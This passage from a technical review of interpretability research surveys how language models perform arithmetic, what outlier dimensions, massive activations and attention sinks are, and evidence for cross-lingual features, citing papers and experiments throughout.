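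Many of their networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6–12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Many of the networks tested had weakened attention, so the percentages don't describe ordinary transformers, but they show that the clock isn't the only way to solve the task.

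Whether the clock and the pizza count as different algorithms depends on the level of description. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) treats them as two ways of breaking up the same geometric operation, which turns two angles into one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a single abstract algorithm behind the different circuits. That would be a weak kind of universality, since a pizza network still wouldn't contain the clock's multiplication step.

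### Rules of thumb in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the arithmetic mechanism in four language models: GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B. Their prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", covered all four basic operations. They kept only problems that the models answered correctly and whose numbers were single tokens.

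In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer. This circuit kept 96% of the model's performance on average, as measured by the right answer's logit relative to the highest logit. About 200 neurons per layer in these MLPs, or 1.5%, were enough to keep performance high.

Most of these neurons responded to a recognisable pattern in the problem. One was most active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, when a number had a certain remainder or digit pattern, or when the two numbers were equal. No such neuron determines the answer alone, but a correct answer such as 158 gets a small boost from each pattern that fits, and together the boosts put it ahead of other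 numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

The researchers matched neurons to heuristics automatically, by comparing the problems that activated each neuron most with the problems each heuristic should apply to. A neuron matched a heuristic if the overlap was above 60%. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implemented at least one heuristic. But the researchers chose the categories of heuristic themselves, and the threshold allows many exceptions.

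The ablations are better evidence that the heuristics matter. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. For each problem, they also tried removing neurons only from the heuristics that should apply to it. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that shouldn't apply.

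Their explanation of the model's mistakes is less complete. They expected the model to fail when too few heuristics applied, but the problems it got wrong had slightly more heuristic neurons on average than the problems it got right. On the failed problems, though, the neurons boosted the correct answer somewhat less in total.

Unlike the toy network, Pythia-6.9B didn't seem to replace an earlier method during training. The final model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually, and at earlier checkpoints they already accounted for an average of 79% of what the heuristics contributed. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every checkpoint analyzed. The analysis began at step 23,000, the first checkpoint examined where the model was good at arithmetic, so the model could have used a different mechanism before then.

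Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Llama models use many of the same neurons whether a problem appears in symbols, in Python code or as a word problem. When the 8-billion-parameter model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors. The copied activations may have carried the answer itself, so the result doesn't explain the original errors, but it does suggest that the neurons aren't tied to one format.

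### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models of similar size, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and reached a conclusion much closer to Nanda's. For sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that the models' activations for a number *a* roughly fit a combination of nine values: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A straight direction combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call this version with four circles a generalised helix.

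These periods suit decimal numbers. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even, and the one with period 10 gives the last digit. The circle with period 100 gives each number from 0 to 99 its own position, but neighbouring numbers are so close together that the shorter periods help tell them apart. The straight direction can distinguish 45 from 145, which have the same position on all four circles.

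To test whether the helix matters for addition, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and patched in activations for the right one. At the best layer, patching in the full activation raised the right answer's logit by 8.34. The helix alone raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions in which the activations varied most and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. The helix did worse than those nine directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models probably use other information about numbers too.

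They propose that GPT-J adds in these steps:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position.
2. MLPs in layers 14–18 use them to construct the helix for *a* + *b*.
3. MLPs in layers 19–27 convert this helix into logits for the answer.

GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts with only 1% of its neurons active and the rest fixed at their average. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to these neurons with values calculated from the helices, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

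The main gap is in the second step. "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" suggests that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the toy network, but it doesn't isolate that calculation. The helix for the sum also explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models at 98%. The paper gives Llama's different MLP design as a possible reason. It also allows that the clock could be one of several methods working together, or that models of other sizes might add differently.

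### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, computes individual sums. They replaced its MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, learned with a method related to the sparse autoencoder. They then traced which features influenced each other and the answer.

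"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths for "36+59=". One estimates the size of the result. Features for adding a number near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92". The other path computes the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5". The answer is 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

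The last-digit features work like an addition table that the model has memorised. They are also active outside explicit arithmetic. One was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 is from 1995. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

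When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the last digits, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced that exchange too and found the same features as before. A model's description of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of which algorithm it runs.

The method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and its features only approximate the original model. Experiments that change the features support the main steps, but a few successful examples are not enough to tell how often the model adds this way.

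### Do these accounts conflict?

Some of the disagreement comes from describing the same neurons differently. Suppose a neuron's input varies as cos(2π(*t* − 65)/100), where *t* is the sum, and the neuron is active only when its input is positive. For sums below 100, it is active from 41 to 89. Nikankin and colleagues could classify it as a range heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe it as following the circle with period 100. A similar neuron with period 10 would respond most to sums ending in one particular digit and look like a remainder heuristic. Haiku's two paths fit either description, since one handles a rough range and the other remainders after division by 10.

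Nikankin's group already regarded periodic features as part of a larger mechanism. It is harder to settle whether the neurons carry out a single calculation. In the toy network, the same trigonometric identities produce the answer for every pair of inputs. Haiku seems to look up the last digit instead, and the heuristics in the other models apply to only some problems. Isolating the multiplication step in GPT-J would make the clock account much stronger. Without that evidence, the helix tells us more about what information the MLPs use than about how they compute with it.

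*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the toy algorithm didn't carry over. Months repeat every 12, so the toy algorithm could answer "what month is six months after August?" by adding angles on a 12-month circle. Llama 3.1 8B does represent months on a circle, but it uses ordinary base-10 addition to get the answer. It adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and then late layers convert this to February. It reuses this general method, with the same neurons, for weekdays and hours.

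Researchers still disagree about how language models compute longer sums. Some describe separate steps for each digit, while *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity and make mistakes when they round it wrongly. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), there is still no unified account of arithmetic in language models.

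### Separating size from training data

Differences in training data and task, as well as size, could explain why Nanda's small network learned a clean algorithm while large language models learned heuristics. Nanda's network was trained only on addition modulo 113, going through the same few thousand pairs tens of thousands of times. A language model's training data mixes ordinary sums with dates, prices and page numbers, and most of it has nothing to do with arithmetic.

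Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, kept model size fixed and changed the training data. They trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, using a tokenizer that gives every number from 0 to 999 its own token, and examined how the models represented those numbers.

Fu's group found periodic patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. But even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text has these patterns, perhaps because people write round numbers more often, so finding them doesn't show that a model can use them. The group therefore ran a stricter test, checking whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder, when divided by the period, from its embedding. They proved that a periodic pattern is necessary for the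 probe to work but isn't sufficient.

Models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters passed this test almost perfectly for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Among the 300-million-parameter models, the result depended heavily on the training text. The table shows how well the probe identified the last digit, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Change to the training text | Score |
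|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| The model sees at most eight numbers together | 77.2 |
| The model sees only one number at a time | 45.0 |
| The model sees only two tokens at a time | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those from other passages | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 0 |

Architecture also mattered. An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, scored about 0 after training on the original text. It had strong periodic patterns, but other differences between the numbers obscured them.

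Fu and colleagues then trained the same 300-million-parameter transformer only on addition. When every number and answer was a single token, the results depended on the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and the random starting point. With one optimiser, the model grokked from one starting point and never generalised from another. With the other, its embeddings had periodic patterns unrelated to decimal digits. When the model trained on ordinary text, however, its representation of numbers developed smoothly. Models of the same size can therefore behave like the toy networks or like a larger language model, depending on their training data.

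Training only on arithmetic can still give stable results. With numbers of up to nine digits, the tokenizer splits each number into blocks of three digits, so the model has to add each block modulo 1,000, with a possible carry. The model developed decimal codes with both optimisers. In base 15 the useful periods became 3, 5 and 15, so they come from the number system and how the tokenizer divides numbers.

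This is good evidence that data and tokenization can produce much of the difference in how models represent numbers. It is weaker evidence about how models add them, because Fu's group mainly studied embeddings and didn't trace how their models calculate.

Smaller language models provide some evidence on that question. Naganna's group found similar shared neurons in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the heuristics aren't unique to the largest of these models. However, the three models come from one family, so they aren't independent evidence. Even in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, the greater-than circuit relies on several neurons that approximate the comparison only in combination.

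A direct test would be to train language models of several sizes on the same text and compare how they add, including the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. The Pythia models would suit this test, but only at the sizes that can add. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter model correctly added two numbers below 100 only 77% of the time, so the smallest models may have no addition mechanism to compare.

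## Outlier dimensions and massive activations: are they a product of size?

The earlier sections asked whether findings from small models hold in larger ones, whereas this one starts from a finding in large models. Extreme activations tend to spread as models in one family grow, but training choices and the design of attention can prevent them at any size researchers have tested. Researchers compressing large models reported that a few coordinates of the activations become enormous at about 6.7 billion parameters, which would make them impossible to study in GPT-2. But GPT-2 and BERT have such coordinates too, and some much larger models have hardly any.

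### Outlier dimensions and 8-bit numbers

Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. The simplest 8-bit method divides every number by the largest one, multiplies by 127 and rounds to a whole number. If the values range from −3.5 to 3.5, the levels they can be rounded to are about 0.03 apart. Adding a single value of 60 widens that gap to 0.47, which leaves only 15 levels for the other values and rounds anything between about −0.24 and 0.24 to zero.

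Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that unusually large activations occur in the same few coordinates at most tokens. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. They chose 6 because keeping all coordinates that reached this magnitude at higher precision nearly eliminated the damage from quantization. They set the two percentages so that their smallest model would have just one outlier dimension, so the definition assumes that small models have them.

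They applied it to ten models from three organisations. The last column gives the median value of each model's most common outlier:

| Model | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | −7 |
| GPT-2, 345 million | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 7 |
| Meta, 125 million | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | −23 |
| GPT-2, 762 million | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | −6 |
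| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | −9 |
| Meta, 1.3 billion | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | −21 |
| Meta, 2.7 billion | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | −16 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | −17 |
| Meta, 6.7 billion | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | −40 |
| Meta, 13 billion | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | −58 |

Between 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the outliers spread from 62% of layers to all of them, and from 28% of token positions to 75%. Dettmers and colleagues called this a phase shift, but the two models come from different organisations and differ in architecture and training data. Within Meta's own series, the change happened somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, with no model in between to show how suddenly. Meta's 125-million-parameter model also had larger outliers than the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which is 48 times its size. The table is good evidence that outliers spread as a family of models grows,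 but weak evidence for a threshold at a particular size.

Dettmers and colleagues doubted that size was the right scale. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The number of outlier dimensions never fell as perplexity improved, but it did not always rise with size, since the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 had fewer than Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter model. They concluded that the growth is gradual when plotted against perplexity and that trends in smaller models might predict it. Perplexity also depends on the amount and quality of training data. The share of layers affected fits this account less well, going from 64% to 52% to 62% and then to 100% as perplexity fell from 15.9 to 13.3.

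They also measured perplexity after quantization. The middle column is for the simplest method, with one scale for each whole matrix. The last is for their own method, which keeps the outlier dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, at 16 bits:

| Parameters | Full precision | Simple 8-bit | 8-bit with 16-bit outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 87.76 | 25.83 |
| 1.3 billion | 15.91 | 16.55 | 15.93 |
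| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 12.45 |

The simple method did the most damage to the smallest model, which doesn't fit well with the idea that outliers only become a problem in larger models. Giving each row and column its own scale lowered the smallest model's score to 35.84, but left the 13-billion-parameter model at 16.48, worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

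The outlier dimensions also matter for attention. With these dimensions set to zero before the attention layers, the average weight on a head's most-attended token fell from 37% to 16% in the 13-billion-parameter model and from 45% to 19% in the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. The smallest model therefore depended on its single outlier dimension about as much as the larger model did on its own.

### Massive activations

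*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) described a more extreme and much rarer kind of value. A massive activation is a single number at a single token, whereas an outlier dimension is large at many tokens. The paper roughly defined an activation as massive if its magnitude was above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, with about 40,000 activations, the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, some exceeded 15,000.

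In Llama 2 7B they always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 of 32 and stay almost constant until layer 30. To find out what they do, Sun and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear, either to zero or to their average over 100 other texts:

| | Llama 2 7B: perplexity | Accuracy | Llama 2 13B: perplexity | Accuracy |
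|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text, and accuracy is the average over five tasks. Zeroing the same number of typical activations did no harm. The model needs the massive activations, but they contain no information about the particular text, so they work like the constant that a layer can add to its output.

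Massive activations are not simply the largest outlier dimensions. By Dettmers's definition, Llama 2 7B had 10 outlier dimensions and Llama 2 13B had 25, and none of these dimensions had massive activations.

### Why attention may need a sink

Tokens with massive activations also tend to be attention sinks, which Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues had described in 2023. The usual explanation for sinks starts from the softmax function, which turns a head's scores into weights. If token *j* has score *s*ⱼ, its weight is

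*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*s*ᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens the head can see. The weights are all positive and add up to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. An induction head that finds no earlier occurrence of the current token still has to put its attention somewhere. If it spread it evenly over 1,000 tokens, it would add an average of unrelated information to the residual stream.

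A sink avoids this. Suppose the first token scores 5 and the other 999 score −5. The first token gets 96% of the attention. If one of the others is a real match and scores 10, it gets 99% and the sink gets almost none. The first token is a convenient sink because every later position can attend to it. Sun and colleagues suggest that full stops also suit this role, since overwriting them loses little meaning.

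Massive activations make a token suitable for this role through the normalisation step before each attention layer. In Llama 2, this step divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For a vector with 4,096 entries that include 2,622 and 1,547, the divisor is about 48. The two large entries become about 55 and 33, while an ordinary 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. The attention layer therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever the original token was. Sun and colleagues found that these tokens also add nearly the same vector to every later position in every text, so the head is adding a nearly fixed vector instead of retrieving information.

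But sinks can exist without massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that changing the normalisation could suppress massive activations and leave the sinks in place. They could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text, and they attribute the usual overlap mostly to normalising before each layer. They also think sinks do more than absorb unused attention, because sinks push some heads towards relying on nearby words.

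The same paper explains how Llama 2 7B produces the massive values. In an early MLP layer, the output in each affected coordinate is approximately

λ(*s* · *h*)²

where *h* is the normalised input, *s* is a direction that these coordinates nearly share, and λ is very large. Few tokens point along *s*, so few are affected, and for those that do, all the coordinates jump together. Layers near the end add values of the opposite sign and cancel them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces the jump to one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single input coordinate, fixed for each model, controls whether it happens.

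This mechanism doesn't require billions of parameters, but it does depend on a type of MLP that multiplies two versions of its input together. GPT-2's MLPs don't do this, so GPT-2 must produce its massive activations in some other way.

### Small models have them too

A year before Dettmers's paper, *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) reported outlier dimensions in BERT and related models. BERT learns to fill in missing words, and its largest version has about 340 million parameters. The paper defined outlier dimensions as coordinates where the learned scale and bias of a layer's final normalisation were both at least three standard deviations from the average, in at least half of the layers. BERT-large and RoBERTa required a looser rule.

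Setting the scale and bias of these coordinates to zero in every layer raised the loss of a 4-layer BERT from 2.26 to 2.93, that of the 12-layer version from 2.30 to 4.53, and that of the 24-layer version from 2.28 to 5.49. Removing random coordinates had almost no effect. The damage grew with model size, though the largest model had three coordinates disabled and the others had two. The location of the outliers seems arbitrary, since two published BERT-base models with the same design had them in different coordinates.

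GPT-2 large seemed more robust. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled its most important coordinate, the loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2. They attributed this to the model's greater size. But disabling six coordinates raised its perplexity more than 300-fold, so their first test may have disabled too few.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied GPT-2 small along with BERT and two similar models. They found a few coordinates whose values were far from zero and often depended on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. The same kinds of token have massive activations in Llama 2. Sun and colleagues later found massive activations at the first token in GPT-2.

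More recently, *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) also reports attention sinks in newly trained models with 124 million parameters, and *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports both sinks and massive activations in Pythia-410M. These phenomena are therefore not limited to large models. However, Dettmers's data for both GPT-2 and Meta's models are consistent with outliers affecting more layers as models grow.

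### Training large models with few outliers

If size caused outlier dimensions, every large model should have them. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested this by keeping the architecture fixed and varying how they trained it. They trained several 6-billion-parameter models from scratch and measured how much accuracy each lost after 8-bit quantization:

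- With strong weight decay (0.1), accuracy fell by 0.09%. With weak weight decay (0.001), it fell by 1.36%.
- Limiting the size of each update, called gradient clipping, made up for weak weight decay. Accuracy didn't fall at all.
- Training in fp16 was worse than training in bf16, another 16-bit format that covers a wider range of numbers. With weight decay of 0.01, the fp16 model lost 1.73%.

They then used the best combination to train models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest averaged 77.3 on eight tasks before quantization and 77.4 after. By comparison, Meta's OPT-66B lost about 42% of its accuracy in an earlier test of 8-bit quantization.

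None of the 6-billion-parameter models had an outlier dimension by Dettmers's definition, not even those with the worst training choices. Large models can therefore lack outlier dimensions, but the experiment doesn't identify which training choice produced them in Meta's models. When Ahmadian and colleagues lowered the threshold from 6 to 4.2, their 410-million-parameter model had one outlier dimension, the 6-billion-parameter model trained in fp16 with weight decay of 0.01 had six, and the other 6-billion-parameter models had none. When they instead counted values more than four standard deviations above a token's average, the fully trained 410-million-parameter model had 55 outlier dimensions and the fully trained 6-billion-parameter model had seven. The number of outlier dimensions can thus rise or fall with model size, depending on the threshold.

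Changes to the architecture can also reduce outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) tested a redesigned transformer block at 7 billion parameters, just above the supposed threshold. Outliers stayed low throughout training, and the model reached the same loss as an ordinary one.

### Attention without sinks

If heads need sinks because they can't attend to nothing, another way of producing no output should make sinks unnecessary. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested a gate that multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, calculated from the current token:

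output = *g* ⊙ Σ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

Here *v*ⱼ is the information the head would copy from token *j*, *g* is the gate and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The weights still sum to one, but the head can now close the gate. In the ordinary model, massive activations and strong sinks both began in layer 6, while the gated model had no significant sink in any layer.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives the figures from this work. The gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. When all heads shared one gate, the activations shrank but 30.1% of the attention stayed on the first token, which again suggests that attention sinks can occur without massive activations. The model had 15 billion parameters in total, and the tests went up to 128,000 tokens, so the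 evidence doesn't cover the largest models or longest contexts now in use.

Gates also work in small models. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* found that a gate reduced both sinks and massive activations in Pythia-410M. When many later tokens attend to the first one during training, the corrections from all of them pass through that token. According to the paper, this pressure may create the massive activations, and a gate reduces it by weakening each correction.

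Not every gate removes the sink. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, the 124-million-parameter models that had only a gate, of a different kind, still had a sink. A learned score that competes for attention but has no token behind it did remove the sink from the first token. That token's share of attention fell to 0.5%, and the attention moved to the learned score. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b uses the same method, and 34–48% of its attention goes to the learned score. Such models still need somewhere to put unused attention, but it no longer has to be a token in the text.

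Sun and colleagues' experiment on a small GPT-2 complicates this explanation. They gave each head an extra learned key and value, which attracted most of the attention, and massive activations disappeared with no loss of performance. When they fixed the extra key and value at zero, which lets a head attend to nothing, massive activations still formed. Being able to attend to nothing wasn't enough to prevent them in that model, which may also have needed the fixed vector that a sink provides.

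These designs can reverse the apparent effect of size. Comparing GPT-2 small with a gated 15-billion-parameter model would show strong sinks in the small model and almost none in the large one.

### One large coordinate can swamp a similarity score

Researchers often compare two activation vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular:

cos(*x*, *y*) = Σ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

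Suppose two unrelated vectors have 768 entries each, as in GPT-2 small, with every entry drawn at random with mean 0 and variance 1. The products of their matching entries mostly cancel, so their cosine similarity is close to 0, typically within about 0.04. If both vectors gain one more entry of 100, the sum of products becomes about 10,000, and each squared length becomes about 768 + 10,000. The similarity rises to 10,000 / 10,768, or about 0.93, even though the other 768 entries are still unrelated.

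With *d* ordinary entries and a shared entry of size *c*, the similarity is about *c*² / (*d* + *c*²), so the result also depends on the model's width:

| Shared entry | 768 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.996 |

A researcher who compared two models with the same outlier would conclude that the narrower one gives words more similar representations. Even without outliers, random vectors have similarities closer to 0 in wider models. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) therefore suggests comparing similarity scores with those of random vectors of the same width.

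Real small models behave much like the example. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average similarity of 0.885 between randomly chosen tokens, and three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of it. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180 while the others averaged about −0.1. When they removed GPT-2's top three coordinates, the new similarity scores explained only 23% of the variation in the old ones, so a ranking of words by their similarity in GPT-2 would have depended mostly on those three coordinates.

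Timkey and van Schijndel found that zeroing one of those coordinates in GPT-2's last layer barely changed the model's output. Kovaleva's group found severe damage, but they disabled coordinates in every layer at once, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Their remedy was to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Similarity scores then agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity in almost every layer. Subtracting the mean alone wasn't enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also varied a lot between tokens.

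### Probes, autoencoders and ablations

The same problem affects probes, because most are trained with a penalty on large weights. Changing a probe's output by 1 takes a weight of 1 on a coordinate whose values vary by 1, but only 0.01 on one whose values vary by 100. A penalty on squared weights is therefore 10,000 times smaller for the second coordinate. Training will favour the large coordinate if it helps at all, even if that coordinate mostly marks full stops. Standardising the coordinates first removes this advantage.

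The problem is worse for sparse autoencoders because their training minimises squared error. A 1% error in an activation of 2,622 adds 687 to the loss, while reconstructing 4,096 activations of 0.2 as zero would add only 164. Unless researchers exclude tokens with massive activations or rescale the activations, training strongly favours using the autoencoder's capacity to reconstruct a constant.

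Ablations can mislead too. Zeroing the massive activations in Llama 2 can stop the model from working, which suggests that they hold vital information. But replacing them with their average can have no effect, which shows that the model just needs a constant. The choice mattered less in GPT-2 small, where ablating with zeros only gave Wang's team noisy results. Dettmers's group also used zeros, so the damage they measured doesn't show that outlier dimensions carry information about the text.

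Leaving the first token out of the analysis excludes all the massive activations in GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, where they occur only at that token. It misses some in Llama 2 7B, where they also occur at a full stop or line break, and in Llama 2 70B, where they also occur at words such as "and" and "of". Llama 2 13B has the simplest pattern of the three Llama models despite being the middle size, so size doesn't predict which tokens to exclude, and researchers have to check each model.

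## Abstract, language-independent and multimodal features in larger models

Outlier dimensions turned out not to require a large model, but researchers at Anthropic have suggested that features for concepts depend on size. They think larger models have features that respond to an idea in any language or wording, and sometimes in pictures, while small models mostly represent words and local patterns. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, whose sizes the company doesn't publish. In open models, researchers have found a lot of sharing between languages, even in a model not much larger than GPT-2 small, but no steady increase with size.

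### Measuring what two languages share

If a model represents meaning separately from language, a text and its translation should activate many of the same features. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with paragraphs on a range of topics, each translated into French and Chinese. For each layer, they listed the features that were active anywhere in each version. They then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one:

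*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Here *A* and *B* are the two sets of active features. The ratio, called the Jaccard index, is lower than one might expect from the share of features in common. If two texts each activate 100 features and share 50, the index is 50/150, or 0.33.

Unrelated texts also share some features, because some features are active on almost any text. Researchers therefore calculate the index for unrelated texts in the same two languages and use it as a baseline.

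Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian to separate the effects of script, language and wording, since people write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The figures below are averages over all layers of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, for 300 sentences:

| What differs between the two texts | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Script (Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters) | 0.73 |
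| Wording (an English sentence and a paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning (English and unrelated Russian) | 0.13 |

In one middle layer, a text has 22 active features on average. Two texts with that many active features share about 12 of them at an index of 0.39 and about 5 at an index of 0.13.

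The index also depends on factors unrelated to the model, such as the length of the text. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that longer samples gave higher overlap. To check whether this was just an accumulation of irrelevant features, they compared the first and last sentences of paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first in translated paragraphs, but less in unrelated ones. This suggests that the model represents the meaning more fully as it gets more context. Because length affects overlap, a fair comparison needs texts of the same length.

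The size of the feature dictionary also affects the overlap. When Karne switched from a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features to one with about 262,000 for the same model, the overlap fell throughout. Every model needs its own dictionary, so a difference between two models could partly come from their dictionaries.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey's group traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The three circuits were very similar:

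1. The word for "small" activates features for small size, and the request for an opposite activates features for antonyms.
2. Together these lead to features for largeness, partly by changing where attention heads attend.
3. Other features track the language of the prompt, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text. They determine whether the output is "large", "grand" or the Chinese equivalent.

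The researchers marked 27 features as multilingual, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts. Only 10 had enough influence on the answer to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three, so the circuits are less alike than the overlap in active features suggests.

They then changed each part separately. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

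These results show that the model can use the same features for the same step in three languages. However, the synonym features controlled the output only at about four times their normal strength, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

The claim about size comes from comparing Haiku with a smaller model. Both had more language-independent features in their middle layers than near the input or output, but Haiku had more overlap between languages. The increase was largest for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features between languages as the smaller model does.

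A comparison of two models can't establish a trend, and Anthropic's summary doesn't give the size of either. The larger model may also have trained on more French and Chinese, which would be enough to increase the sharing of features between languages.

### A feature for a bridge and a feature for broken code

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three sparse autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model.

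The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

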